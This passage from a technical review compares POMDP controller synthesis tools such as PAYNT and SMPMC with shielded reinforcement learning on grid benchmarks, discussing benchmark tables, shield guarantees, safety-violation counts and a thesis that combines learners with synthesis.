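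In the hardest version, one agent sees only whether an obstacle is directly to its east, and the other only whether one is directly to its west. Each agent has just two possible observations, which leaves 8⁴ = 4,096 controllers per agent and about 17 million pairs. Yet the search took 17 minutes, probably because the full-sight bound is much too optimistic for agents that see so little, so PAYNT has to split families many more times before it can discard them. The best pair needed 9.77 steps on average, compared with 6.76 when the agents could see all adjacent obstacles.

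The search method matters too. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran abstraction refinement and counterexamples separately and in combination, with a limit of 30 minutes:

| Problem | Candidates | Combined | Refinement alone | Counterexamples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel, two nodes | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ | Under 1 s | 104 s | Timeout |
| Larger maze, three nodes | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 38 s | 37 s | Timeout |
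| Herman's token-passing protocol | 3.1 × 10⁶ | 18 s | 61 s | Timeout |
| Slippery grid, four nodes | 6.5 × 10⁴ | 22 s | 64 s | 22 s |
| Power manager, one queue | 1.6 × 10⁴ | 138 s | 110 s | 757 s |

The combined method was the fastest on Refuel, which has by far the largest design space here. Counterexamples alone typically removed much of a design space quickly, then stalled because the remaining failures had no short explanation that would rule out many other controllers. They did well on the slippery grid because they avoided the very large MDP that refinement has to solve. The combined method wasn't always the fastest, but it never timed out on these problems, so a user doesn't need to know in advance which method will suit a problem.

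### Comparison with two optimisation methods

Most other controller-based methods for constrained POMDPs optimise randomised controllers. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared PAYNT with two of them. Constrained non-linear programming (CNLP) treats the search for a controller as one large optimisation problem with a cost limit. Projected gradient ascent (PGA) improves the controller step by step and projects it back within the limit. The figures for both methods come from Wray and Czuprynski's *Scalable Gradient Ascent for Controllers in Constrained POMDPs* (2022), which also demonstrated its gradient method on a robot in a real home.

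The table gives each method's average discounted reward, its average discounted cost, and the time it took to find its best controller.

| Problem | Cost limit | CNLP | PGA | PAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milos-97 | 10 | 23.2 / 10.0 / 741 s | 16.9 / 10.0 / 564 s | 31.6 / 10.0 / 7 s |
| tiger-grid | 18 | −0.25 / 19.4 / 5,685 s | −0.76 / 19.9 / 735 s | 0.0 / 0.0 / 1 s |
| query-s3 | 53 | 261.2 / 14.6 / 3 s | 344.1 / 8.7 / 166 s | 509.5 / 15.7 / 1,453 s |
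| query-s4 | 60 | Timeout | 342.4 / 8.8 / 336 s | 456.9 / 18.4 / 791 s |

PAYNT found the controller with the highest reward on all four problems. Its controllers had one to three memory nodes, while the other methods' best controllers had five or ten. On tiger-grid, both CNLP and PGA exceeded the cost limit of 18. PAYNT can't return a controller that breaks the limit in the model, because it rejects any controller whose computed cost is too high.

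The tiger-grid result is less impressive than it looks, however. PAYNT's controller earns no reward and incurs no cost, so it apparently avoids every action that carries either. That is enough to satisfy the constraint and beat a negative reward.

On query-s3, PAYNT took nearly nine times as long to find its best controller as PGA took to find its own, and almost 500 times as long as CNLP. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that on every problem PAYNT had already beaten the other two methods within one second, and that it spent the rest of the time improving its own result. The exact time ratios mean little, because they ran only PAYNT and copied the other figures. The two query problems don't test how well the methods handle constraints, since every controller stayed far below the cost limit.

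The comparison leaves out methods that plan with beliefs. Andriushchenko and colleagues say these methods can scale well but produce policies that are harder to explain. The comparison therefore supports a claim only about small controllers on four small problems, the largest with 81 states.

### Joining a satisfiability solver to a model checker

PAYNT's counterexample method fills in every hole before it checks a controller, and then has to work out which holes caused the failure. In November 2025, Heck and colleagues introduced a method that checks controllers while they are still incomplete. They call it satisfiability modulo probabilistic model checking, or SMPMC. It works as follows:

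1. An SMT solver fills the holes one after another.
2. As it does so, a model checker computes the best value that full sight could achieve with the remaining holes still open.
3. If this value is below the required threshold, no way of filling the remaining holes can succeed. The choices made so far form a conflict.
4. SMPMC removes from the conflict any choice that affects only states the agent can no longer reach.
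5. The solver records the conflict, backtracks, and never tries that combination again.

Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a beetle on a small grid of coloured tiles. The beetle must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour, and in different directions on blue and yellow tiles. Suppose the solver has chosen north on yellow, south on red and west on blue, but hasn't yet chosen a direction for green. The model checker finds that the beetle can't reach its target whatever it does on green. The beetle also never reaches a red tile, so the choice for red doesn't matter. The solver can therefore rule out all 16 policies that go north on yellow and west on blue.

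PAYNT's refinement uses the same full-sight bound, but it uses its own scoring rule to decide where to split. SMPMC leaves this decision to the solver, which learns from earlier conflicts. The solver can also handle extra requirements written as logical formulas. For example, the user can require a policy that fits into a decision tree with a given number of nodes, or one that works in several environments. For the latter, the solver proposes a policy and then looks for an environment in which that policy fails. If it finds one, it adds that environment to the requirements and tries again.

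Heck and colleagues compared SMPMC with PAYNT on 372 benchmarks, with a limit of 30 minutes each:

| Type of problem | Benchmarks | Solved by SMPMC | Solved by PAYNT's best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller or program that meets a threshold | 106 | 88 | 86 |
| The same with a cost limit or a decision tree | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| One policy for several environments | 82 | 43 | 43 |
| One decision tree for several environments | 112 | 77 | Not supported |

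Where both tools apply, SMPMC and PAYNT solve nearly the same number of problems, but often different ones. Among the benchmarks with several environments, each tool solved 16 that the other could not. Heck and colleagues themselves wrote the PAYNT extension used in that comparison.

Heck and colleagues added a cost limit to the maze benchmark with 9.4 million candidates. SMPMC found a solution in 0.47 seconds, compared with 134 seconds for PAYNT's counterexample method. On a version with no solution, SMPMC took 1.5 seconds to prove that none exists, while PAYNT ran out of time.

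PAYNT's refinement remained stronger on some problems with huge design spaces. It found memoryless controllers for three drone models and a version of Rocks in under 13 seconds each, while SMPMC found none within the limit. In a task where two agents push boxes, PAYNT took 15 seconds to find two-node controllers and SMPMC took 485. But refinement can fail on larger grids. On a Refuel model with 6,834 states, it found no acceptable controller even without memory, while SMPMC found one in 15 seconds.

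SMPMC only determines whether some controller meets a given threshold. To find the best controller, a user would have to repeat the search with stricter thresholds. The last search, which has to show that no better controller exists, can be far harder than the others. On a smaller Refuel model, PAYNT found a two-node controller that met the threshold in 0.7 seconds. On a version of the same problem that Heck and colleagues list as having no solution, every tool ran out of time before proving that none exists.

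### The objection to fixed memory

SMPMC, like PAYNT, searches a finite design space, so someone still has to choose how much memory the controller may have. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, argue that performance depends heavily on this choice and that no algorithm can compute the amount of memory needed. They therefore call controller synthesis "brittle in practice".

In the example, an agent has to visit certain states again and again while avoiding others. It must go right in one state and then down in another, but the two states look the same to it. A memoryless agent that always goes right gets stuck in the second state, and one that goes down in the first state enters a forbidden state. No memoryless controller has any chance of success. A planner that tracks the agent's belief finds a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.8.

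The example shows only that one node can be too few. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that more memory may help, and two nodes would be enough to go right once and then down. As *Search and Explore* (2023) notes, nobody knows in advance how many nodes are needed, so a synthesis tool can try larger controllers when smaller ones fail.

Suppose the task is to reach a goal with a probability above some threshold. If any policy can do this, it exceeds the threshold within a finite number of steps. An agent needs only finite memory to follow the policy for that long, so a search through ever larger controllers would eventually succeed, given unlimited time. But if no policy exceeds the threshold, the search never ends. If an algorithm could always compute the largest amount of memory worth trying, the search could stop there and settle whether a suitable policy exists. Madani and colleagues proved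 that no algorithm can settle this for every POMDP. The full-sight bound sometimes shows that more memory can't help, but there is no general test.

How much a memory limit reduces a controller's reward depends on the problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared PAYNT with InfJESP, a method that repeatedly improves each agent's controller in response to the other's. In a box-pushing task, PAYNT's controllers scored 224.7 with two nodes per agent, while InfJESP's scored 219.2 with 85 and 89 nodes. In DecTiger, a problem in which two agents listen for a tiger before opening a door, PAYNT's controllers scored −2.28 with three nodes per agent, while InfJESP's scored 8.22 with 43 and 48. The two tools define nodes differently, so the sizes are not directly comparable. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute PAYNT's poor result in DecTiger partly to the amount of memory a good controller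 needs and partly to the agents' noisy observations, which make the model much larger.

The main argument for accepting a memory limit is that small controllers are easier to check and use. A four-node controller in an eleven-cell maze induces a Markov chain with at most 44 states, which a model checker can analyse almost instantly. To run the controller, an agent only looks up its next action and memory node, whereas a belief-based planner must track where the agent might be and may have to search for each action. In 2022, Andriushchenko and colleagues also cited earlier work suggesting that small controllers are easier to explain and generalise better.

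Belief-based planning can also fail on larger problems. Zhou and colleagues tested their planner on reaching a goal while avoiding traps, and its probability of success fell from 0.334 on a 50-by-50 grid to zero on a 120-by-120 grid.

Heck and colleagues show how simple a useful policy can be with an agent that has to collect four rocks on a six-by-six grid without knowing where they are. SMPMC found a decision tree with five nodes that works for every arrangement of the rocks, and proved that no smaller tree does. The tree makes two comparisons and chooses among at most three actions. On each move, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of slipping to the left, and under this policy it uses the slips to spiral through the grid until it has visited every cell.

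## Shielded reinforcement learning on six grid scenarios

PAYNT determines every choice before the agent's first step. A shield only removes the actions that could lead to a bad state or put the goal out of reach, and a learner chooses among the rest. To identify which actions to remove, the shield needs a record of where the agent might be and a list of the situations from which the agent can still succeed.

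### One step in the maze

The record is the belief support. If the agent has support B, takes action a and then observes z, its new support is

B′ = { s′ : O(s′) = z, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }

Unlike the update of a full belief, this needs no probabilities.

The list is the winning region W. The shield ν allows an action if every support that could result from it is in W:

ν(B) = { a : B′ is in W for every observation z that could follow a }

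Take the slippery maze again, with the goal in cell 10 and traps in cells 9 and 11:

```
1   2   3   4   5
6       7       8
9      10      11
```

Suppose the agent knows only that it is in cell 6 or cell 8. It can move north or south, but either move may fail and leave it in place.

| Action | Possible next cells | Possible next supports | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1, 5, 6, 8 | {1}, {5}, {6, 8} | Allows |
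| South | 9, 11, 6, 8 | {9, 11}, {6, 8} | Blocks |

If the agent has just come down from the junction, its support is {7} and the shield allows both moves.

Every support without a trap is winning in this maze. Even an agent that could be in any of the three passages can go north and see which cell it reaches. The shield therefore blocks only moves south in a passage when the agent isn't certain it is in the middle one.

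The shield blocks any action that could cause a collision, however small the chance. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) describes a robot on a six-by-six grid that moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. Noisy sensors leave it unsure whether it is in the second or third cell of the top row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. The shield blocks the robot from moving east, although it would hit the obstacle only if it was in the third cell and moved two cells, a chance of less than one in five.

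Sheng and colleagues use a planner that represents the support with a sample of possible states. If the sample misses a state, the shield may allow an unsafe action, so their basic method is safe only when the sample is large enough. The shields in the learning experiments below avoid this problem by tracking the support exactly.

### Building the winning region from simple policies

Computing W is the most resource-intensive step. The direct way is to treat each belief support as one state of a large, fully observable MDP and solve that MDP. Junges and colleagues tried this on twelve models with the model checker Storm. With limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory, it finished on only three.

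Their faster method looks for simple policies in the original POMDP and assembles the winning region from the results:

1. A solver searches for a memoryless policy that wins from some set C of states. The policy may choose at random among several actions.
2. The method groups the states in C by observation. Each group is a winning belief support, because the same policy works from all its members.
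3. The method adds a shortcut, an extra action that means "follow the policy just found from here on". It counts as reaching the goal from any state in C and as entering a bad state from anywhere else.
4. The search repeats, with the shortcuts available, until the solver finds no new winning support.

In the first step, the solver has to satisfy four conditions:

- The policy has at least one action for every observation.
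- C contains no bad states.
- If the policy might take action a in a state in C, every possible successor is also in C.
- Every state in C that is not a goal has a number called its rank, and some action of the policy can lead from it to a state of lower rank.

The third condition keeps the agent inside C. The fourth guarantees a path to the goal, because there are finitely many states and the rank can't keep falling without reaching a goal.

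In the maze, the first round might find a policy that turns inwards at both corners, tosses a coin in the corridor, and goes south at the junction and in the passage. This policy wins from cells 1 to 5 and cell 7, but not from cells 6 and 8, where going south leads into a trap. In the second round, a policy can go north in every passage and take the shortcut after observing a corner or the junction. This adds the support {6, 7, 8}, so the two rounds together cover the whole maze.

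The combined policy has memory, since it behaves differently in the passage before and after the switch, but the user doesn't have to choose the amount of memory in advance. Junges and colleagues compared the shortcut method with an older one that searches for one policy at a time and requires the user to fix both the memory size and the longest path to consider. With two memory nodes and paths of up to 30 steps, the older method ran out of time on six of the twelve models and found no policy for either version of Obstacle. With the best settings for each model, found by hand, it was sometimes faster than the shortcut method. It found a policy for the smaller Evade in 12 seconds, while the shortcut method took 49. On the larger Obstacle, however, it needed five memory nodes and 195 seconds, while the shortcut method took less than one second.

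The method needs to store only the largest winning supports, because every subset of a winning support is also winning. For example, if an agent can win without knowing which of ten cells it is in, it can also win when it has narrowed the possibilities to three of them.

### How the computation scales

Junges and colleagues tested two versions of each grid scenario on a single core of a laptop. The table shows how long they ran the computation of the winning region until there was nothing more to add. Carr and colleagues later used the left-hand version for learning.

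| Scenario | States | Time | States, other version | Belief supports, other version | Time, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 37 | 2 s | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 s |
| Refuel | 270 | 6 s | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 s |
| Rocks | 331 | 19 s | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s |
| Evade | 4,232 | 142 s | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 613 s |
| Intercept | 4,705 | 116 s | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 86 s |
| Avoid | 5,976 | 167 s | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s |

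Carr and colleagues list exactly the same times for their six shields but describe a different computer, so the times probably come from the earlier runs.

The largest versions of Avoid and Rocks came close to the 15-minute limit. Avoid had the most states and Rocks had the most belief supports, but neither number predicts the time well. The second version of Refuel has more supports than the larger version of Avoid but took three seconds. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the number of possible supports grows exponentially with the number of states that look alike, which is one reason for building shields from parts.

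Finding one safe policy is much quicker than finding the whole region. For the largest Avoid model, it took 40 seconds instead of 745. A shield built from that first result would be just as safe but would restrict the agent to the situations covered so far. In the smaller Avoid model, the first search covered about 370,000 supports and the full search covered about 10¹⁵.

Even the full search can miss winning supports that need more complicated policies. The shield then blocks some safe actions. Junges and colleagues report that the regions they found matched the largest possible ones on their benchmarks. They could probably check this only on the three models where the direct method finished.

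### What the shield guarantees

Assume that the model's graph is right and that the agent's initial support is in the winning region. Carr and colleagues then give two guarantees:

- An agent that takes only allowed actions never enters a bad state. This holds from the first training episode, however badly the agent plays.
- If the agent's policy is also fair, the agent reaches the goal with probability one.

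A policy is fair if, in any situation that keeps recurring, it keeps trying every allowed action. Without fairness, the shield can't ensure that the agent reaches the goal. In the maze, an agent could go east whenever it is in the left corner and west whenever it is in the corridor, and so move between cells 1 and 2 forever. The shield allows both moves because the agent could still reach the goal from either cell.

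Fairness is enough because from every support in the winning region there is some path to the goal that stays inside the region. Suppose that, wherever the agent is, it has a chance of at least p of completing such a path within the next N steps. The probability that it still hasn't reached the goal after k · N steps is then at most

(1 − p)^k

which approaches zero as k grows. A learner that keeps giving every allowed action some minimum probability meets this condition, and Junges and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning policies are fair. But a trained agent that always takes its highest-rated action may not be. It remains safe and loses the guarantee of reaching the goal.

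Since p can be tiny, the theorem sets no useful limit on how long the agent takes. Carr and colleagues mention that designers can compute shields for tasks with a deadline. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead uses a limited horizon to avoid computing the whole region in advance. At each step, the planner lists the belief supports the agent could reach within the next H steps and works backwards from the last step. It keeps a support if the support is not unsafe and some action leads only to supports kept for the following step. The resulting shield covers only those H steps, so the planner must compute a new one as the agent moves.

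The condition on the graph is harder to check than the condition on fairness. Carr, Jansen and colleagues argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier version of the learning paper, that engineers often know whether a transition is possible even when they can only guess its probability. That is plausible for a rover that may slip by one cell, but less so when the danger comes from errors in perception. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

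When no reliable model is available, one option is to learn one from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for fully observed environments. It estimates a set of models that should contain the real one and builds a shield that works for all of them. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, so there is still a small chance that the real environment lies outside the set.

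### Training with and without a shield

Carr and colleagues gave their learners a shield, a state estimator, or both. The shield removes blocked actions before the learner chooses. The state estimator gives the learner the current belief support as an extra input but does not restrict its actions.

Könighofer and colleagues call the first arrangement pre-shielding. In post-shielding, the learner picks any action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. Post-shielding is easier to add to existing software, but it can interfere with learning. If the shield swaps "south" for "north", the algorithm may wrongly credit the resulting reward to "south".

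The experiments used five deep learning algorithms. DQN and DDQN estimate the long-term reward of each action, REINFORCE and PPO adjust the policy directly, and SAC combines the two approaches. The SAC version used here also had a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier observations. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes and the others for 100,000 steps. Episodes lasted up to 100 steps, or 350 in Evade. Carr and colleagues mostly kept the software's default settings and didn't tune each algorithm for each scenario, so better settings might have narrowed some of the gaps.

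The shield makes a large difference to an agent that acts at random, which is roughly how a learner starts. In Obstacle, a random agent without a shield crashes after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore receives the reward for success many times early in training, while the unshielded one mostly crashes.

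In Avoid, the unshielded learner learned to stay in a corner that the patrols can't reach. This loses one point per step and scores about −100 per episode, compared with 991 for the best policy. Being caught scores −1,000, so the rewards did little to encourage leaving the corner.

The state estimator helped too, but less. In Obstacle, a shielded REINFORCE agent that saw only its observations needed about 2,000 episodes to learn the task, and one that also received the belief support learned it much faster. However, knowing where it might be didn't make an unshielded agent safe. Carr and colleagues gave one the observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow, and it still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

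An example from Obstacle helps explain why. An unshielded DQN agent could be in either of two columns, and going south from the second risked a collision. The agent predicted a total reward of 784 for going south and 733 for going west. It went south twice and hit an obstacle. When its support contained only cells in the second column, it predicted −456 for south and 499 for west. So it had learned that the move was dangerous there, but still chose it when it might be in the other column. A shield blocks the move as long as the second column remains possible.

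Partial observability was the main difficulty in these scenarios. When Carr and colleagues made the full state visible, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six, even without a shield. Rewarding the agent for getting closer to its target sped up learning in the first 1,000 episodes but could lower final performance, apparently because it encouraged unshielded agents to take risks.

Even with a shield, DQN and DDQN had trouble finding the best policy in Intercept, possibly because they had too little data to learn to interpret the belief supports. In the earlier version of the paper, Carr and colleagues wrote that shielded agents needed an order of magnitude fewer training episodes. In the published version, they claim only that a shield can speed up learning and improve the final result, which fits the mixed evidence better.

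### Violations, and what happens when the shield is removed

Carr and colleagues counted safety violations for REINFORCE during and after training. They also tested agents that trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either all at once or gradually. When the shield is removed gradually, it is active with probability p, which falls from 1 to 0. This lets the agent sometimes take a forbidden action and learn from the result while the shield still prevents most mistakes.

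| Training condition | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

According to the original caption, these figures are violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one. They are probably the number of episodes with a violation out of 5,000, averaged over the six scenarios. If so, the unshielded agent violated safety in 63 per cent of episodes during training and 20 per cent afterwards. The table doesn't report results for each scenario, so the averages may hide large differences between them.

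The zeros follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the software works and that the simulated environments match the model. The figure of 1,023 is more informative. After thousands of episodes, with penalties for failure in most of the scenarios, the unshielded agent still failed one time in five. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a grid world with lava, where the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

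Sudden removal worked poorly because the agent had never needed to learn which moves were dangerous. The shield was presumably active for the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations would fall in the remaining 4,000, affecting nearly half of those episodes. Gradual removal did far better. The low count during training must be partly due to the shield still being on some of the time, but the agent also made only five violations afterwards.

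Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". Their table supports a weaker claim, because it shows five violations in 5,000 episodes, and nothing guarantees that the rate will stay that low once the shield is gone. They suggest removing a shield when it is too cautious and the "bad" states are unfortunate but not critical. Another reason to remove it is that the trained network is simpler to analyse by itself.

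### When the shield helps little or lowers performance

In Evade, a random agent reached the escape door about 1 per cent of the time without a shield and 8 per cent with one. The theorem guarantees that a random shielded agent will eventually reach the door, but episodes have a time limit. Since the shield prevents capture, the other 92 per cent of shielded episodes must have run out of time. The learner still had to play many episodes before it earned any reward.

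The shield also barely improved learning in Evade. It often blocked nothing, and when it did block a move, the agent usually had an equally good alternative. In one recorded run, the shield blocked south and the agent went east, which was just as useful. Later the shield blocked south and east, and the agent scanned the grid, which reduced the number of possible positions. The blocked moves also rarely led to a collision.

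In Refuel, the shield lowered performance when episodes were very short. The rover can reach its goal in under 13 steps if it is lucky with its movements, but it may run out of energy on the way. An unshielded agent learned to take this risk and succeeded in many episodes. The shield made the rover turn back and recharge before it strayed too far from a station, so the shielded agent never reached the goal in time. With longer episodes, the rover could make several attempts, and the shield no longer put it at a disadvantage.

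The unshielded agent earned its higher reward by violating the specification. Carr and colleagues present the result as a case where shields "degrade performance", which is true if performance is measured by reward. A designer who would accept the unshielded agent's behaviour should probably write a different specification, with a limit on risk instead of a ban.

### The price of allowing no risk

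Könighofer and colleagues compare such limits with an absolute ban in a fully observed grid, where a drone has to deliver a package while wind sometimes pushes it towards buildings. The shield blocks an action if the chance of a crash within the next 20 steps would exceed a threshold even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards.

With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long detour around a building and ended with a lower reward. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone. It also learned faster and got a higher reward than with no shield or a zero threshold, though it crashed more than with a zero threshold.

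But such a threshold doesn't cap the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a risky action has a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a safe action is always available. A shield with a threshold of 10 per cent allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could always behave safely from then on. An agent that takes it four times in a row has a 34 per cent chance of disaster. A ban on all risk avoids this problem, because the total risk stays at zero however many actions the agent takes.

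Otherwise, the benefits they list resemble those Carr and colleagues found: safety during and after training, and often faster learning when rewards are rare. They add that in fully observed environments, an algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with one, as long as the shield doesn't change over time, because the learner then faces a different MDP with fewer actions. But a shield can also slow learning, because an agent may understand its task better after exploring unsafe states.

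They regard the computing effort as an open problem. Shields for fully observed environments can handle billions of states, partly because designers can leave out any feature that doesn't affect safety. The largest POMDP for which Junges and colleagues computed a winning region had 13,021 states.

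## Synthesis and shielding compared directly on the evasion scenario

*Using Reinforcement Learning and Inductive Synthesis for Designing Robust Controllers in POMDPs* (Hudák, 2024), a master's thesis from Brno University of Technology, compares PAYNT with the shielding software of Carr and colleagues on the same models. It reports the results in one short paragraph. On a version of Evade with a seven-by-seven grid and a view radius of 2, PAYNT found a viable policy before the shielding software had finished its shield and begun training. PAYNT also did better on some other models. Computing a shield was infeasible on grids wider than ten cells.

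Hudák's paragraph on this comparison shows only which of the two programs produced something usable first on one model. Hudák recorded no times, and the paragraph doesn't include the criteria for viability, the other models PAYNT did better on, how long the shield computation ran on the wider grids before Hudák gave up, or a score for a shielded agent.

Published times make that order plausible. The model has 8,108 states, as does the larger Evade model, whose winning region took Junges and colleagues 613 seconds to compute. PAYNT can return its first acceptable controller at any point in its search. But training could also start with a shield built from the first winning policy, and Hudák doesn't say whether the software computed the full region before training began.

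The limit of ten cells is harder to interpret because a grid's width is a poor guide to the number of states in the model. Intercept on a 15-by-15 grid has 100,801 states, nearly eight times as many as the largest model for which Junges and colleagues computed a region. Refuel on a 20-by-20 grid has only 6,834, fewer than Evade on a seven-by-seven grid. The limit therefore probably differs between scenarios.

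The comparison also comes from the university where PAYNT was developed. Milan Češka, who supervised the thesis, and Roman Andriushchenko, who advised on it, are two of PAYNT's authors. The result still deserves consideration, but an independent repetition with recorded times would be much stronger evidence. No later study appears to have provided one. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner with SAYNT, an extension of PAYNT that also explores beliefs, but includes no shielded agent. Heck and colleagues compare synthesis tools only with one another.

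### PAYNT, a learner without a shield, and the two combined

The thesis describes another experiment in more detail, comparing PAYNT with reinforcement learning and with a combination of the two in which a trained agent gives PAYNT hints. None of the agents had a shield, so this experiment can't answer the question from the short paragraph.

Hudák gave PAYNT 600 seconds per model and noted that more time generally brought no substantial improvement. The learners used DQN, DDQN or PPO with a recurrent network. On four of the models, the aim was to maximise the probability of reaching the goal:

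| Model | States | PAYNT | Learner's best score | PAYNT with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade, 7 by 7 | 8,108 | 0.932 | 1.0 | 0.964 |
| Intercept, 7 by 7 | 4,705 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.979 |
| Intercept, 15 by 15 | 100,801 | 0.0 | 0.65 | 0.836 |
| Refuel, 20 by 20 | 6,834 | 0.004 | 0.0 | 0.214 |

On the others, the aim was to minimise a cost, such as the number of steps or of lost data packets:

| Model | States | PAYNT | Learner's best score | PAYNT with hints |
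|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade, 5 by 5, view radius 23 | 1,961 | 17 | 53.6 | 17 |
| Large grid | 900 | No controller found | 160 | 118.7 |
| Network | 17,253 | 11.07 | 9.7 | 10.69 |
| Rocks | 11,017 | 46 | 37 | 46 |

PAYNT also clearly beat the learner on two tiny models with ten states each, where hints made no difference.

The learner did better than PAYNT on Network and Rocks, and it made some progress on the large Intercept model, where PAYNT alone found nothing. PAYNT did much better on the small Evade model, where the agent's view covers the whole grid. Both methods failed almost completely on Refuel.

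The PAYNT column may understate what the tool could do at the time, because Hudák used one search option and warned that others might perform better. The last column has two advantages over the first. Its 600 seconds exclude the time spent training the agent, and each of its figures is the best result from several ways of producing and using the hints.

### How a learner passes hints to PAYNT

A neural network is hard to turn into a controller directly, so Hudák observes what the trained agent does and passes a summary to PAYNT:

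1. The program runs the agent for about 50 episodes and counts how often it takes each action after each observation. It can leave out episodes that don't reach the goal.
2. For each observation, it drops the actions that the agent rarely took.
3. From the remaining actions, it estimates how many memory nodes each observation needs. An agent that reacts to the same observation in different ways may be using its memory to decide.
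4. It ranks the observations by how much the action counts vary. If PAYNT needs more memory, it adds nodes for the top tenth of the list first.

Hudák uses a small example to show how much such hints can reduce the search. The first observation offers four actions, the second five and the third three, so without memory there are 4 · 5 · 3 = 60 ways to assign actions. With two memory nodes for the first observation, three for the second and one for the third, there are 4² · 5³ · 3 = 6,000. If the agent always goes west after the third observation, PAYNT can fix that choice, which leaves 2,000.

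PAYNT can use the hints to search only the suggested actions or to search those actions first. Restricting the search usually worked badly because it removed too many good controllers. It gave the best result only on Network, where the agent had suggested several actions for many observations, and tied with searching the suggested actions first on the large grid.

The hints helped most on the 15-by-15 Intercept model. PAYNT alone couldn't find a controller with any chance of success, but with the agent's hints it found one with two memory nodes that succeeds with probability 0.836. This probability is higher than the agent's own best score, and it is exact for the model, whereas the agent's score is an estimate from a few runs.

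On Refuel, the hints came from an agent that had never reached the goal but had learned to drive to the first fuel station and stay there. Reaching the goal takes at least 43 suitable actions in a row, so an agent that starts by acting at random almost never earns the reward. Hudák suggests that the hints were enough to get PAYNT through the first part of the route, and that PAYNT could then work out the rest. The resulting controller still fails almost four times out of five.

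Hudák attributes the improvement on the large grid mainly to the hints making PAYNT add memory more aggressively, and less to what the agent had learned. A user might get the same benefit without training an agent by raising PAYNT's memory settings.

On the seven-by-seven Intercept model, hints lowered the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.979. Hudák doesn't explain the drop, but the ten-minute time limit is a likely cause. PAYNT rarely finished searching even the memoryless controllers on these large models. If the hints made it start with controllers that resembled the agent, it may have run out of time before reaching the better one it finds without hints.

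### Hints in both directions

Hudák also ran the two programs in a loop so that each could help the other. PAYNT searches for 60 seconds at a time, and the learner then trains using the resulting controller. In the "hard" version, the controller chooses the actions for part of the training, and the agent learns from the recorded runs. In the "soft" version, the agent still chooses, but the program raises the probability of the action the controller would choose.

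| Model | PAYNT alone | Hard loop | Soft loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade, 7 by 7 | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.932 |
| Intercept, 15 by 15 | 0.0 | 0.537 | 0.427 |
| Refuel, 10 by 10 | 0.077 | 0.351 | 0.337 |
| Refuel, 20 by 20 | 0.0008 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

The loop gave the learner its first successful runs on the larger Refuel model, because even a poor controller sometimes reaches the goal. On the smaller Refuel model, it raised PAYNT's result more than fourfold. But it didn't improve PAYNT's result on Evade, and on Network the result worsened from 11.1 to at least 13.2 (lower is better). Hudák found that the agent tended to imitate the controller while PAYNT adapted to the agent, so the two could settle on the same mediocre policy. Results also varied considerably between runs with the same settings.

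PAYNT's value for the larger Refuel model is 0.0008 here and 0.004 in the earlier table. Both are close to zero, but they can differ because the results of an unfinished search depend on the settings and the time allowed.

### What a goal probability of 0.932 leaves open

For Evade, PAYNT's specification was to maximize the probability of reaching the escape door, with no separate limit on the probability of capture. Hudák notes when discussing the loop that the learners had been trained to avoid traps, while PAYNT's specification covered only the goal. The learners' penalty for entering a trap was as large as their reward for success.

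PAYNT's controller fails to reach the door in about one run in fifteen. Those runs could end in capture, or the agent could wander forever without being caught. The published figure covers both cases, so the probability of capture could be anything from 0 to 0.068. Model checking the same controller for capture would give the exact value, but Hudák doesn't report it.

A shield rules out capture. If one exists from the agent's starting position, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal is 1, so PAYNT's controller, which reaches it with probability 0.932, is not optimal.

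Even an untrained agent that chooses at random among the allowed actions achieves this value, and it scores better than PAYNT's controller on PAYNT's own measure, which sets no time limit. But it would be a poor choice in practice, because such an agent rarely reached the door within the time limit in the tests by Carr and colleagues. PAYNT's controller may well be far quicker, but Hudák doesn't report how long it takes.

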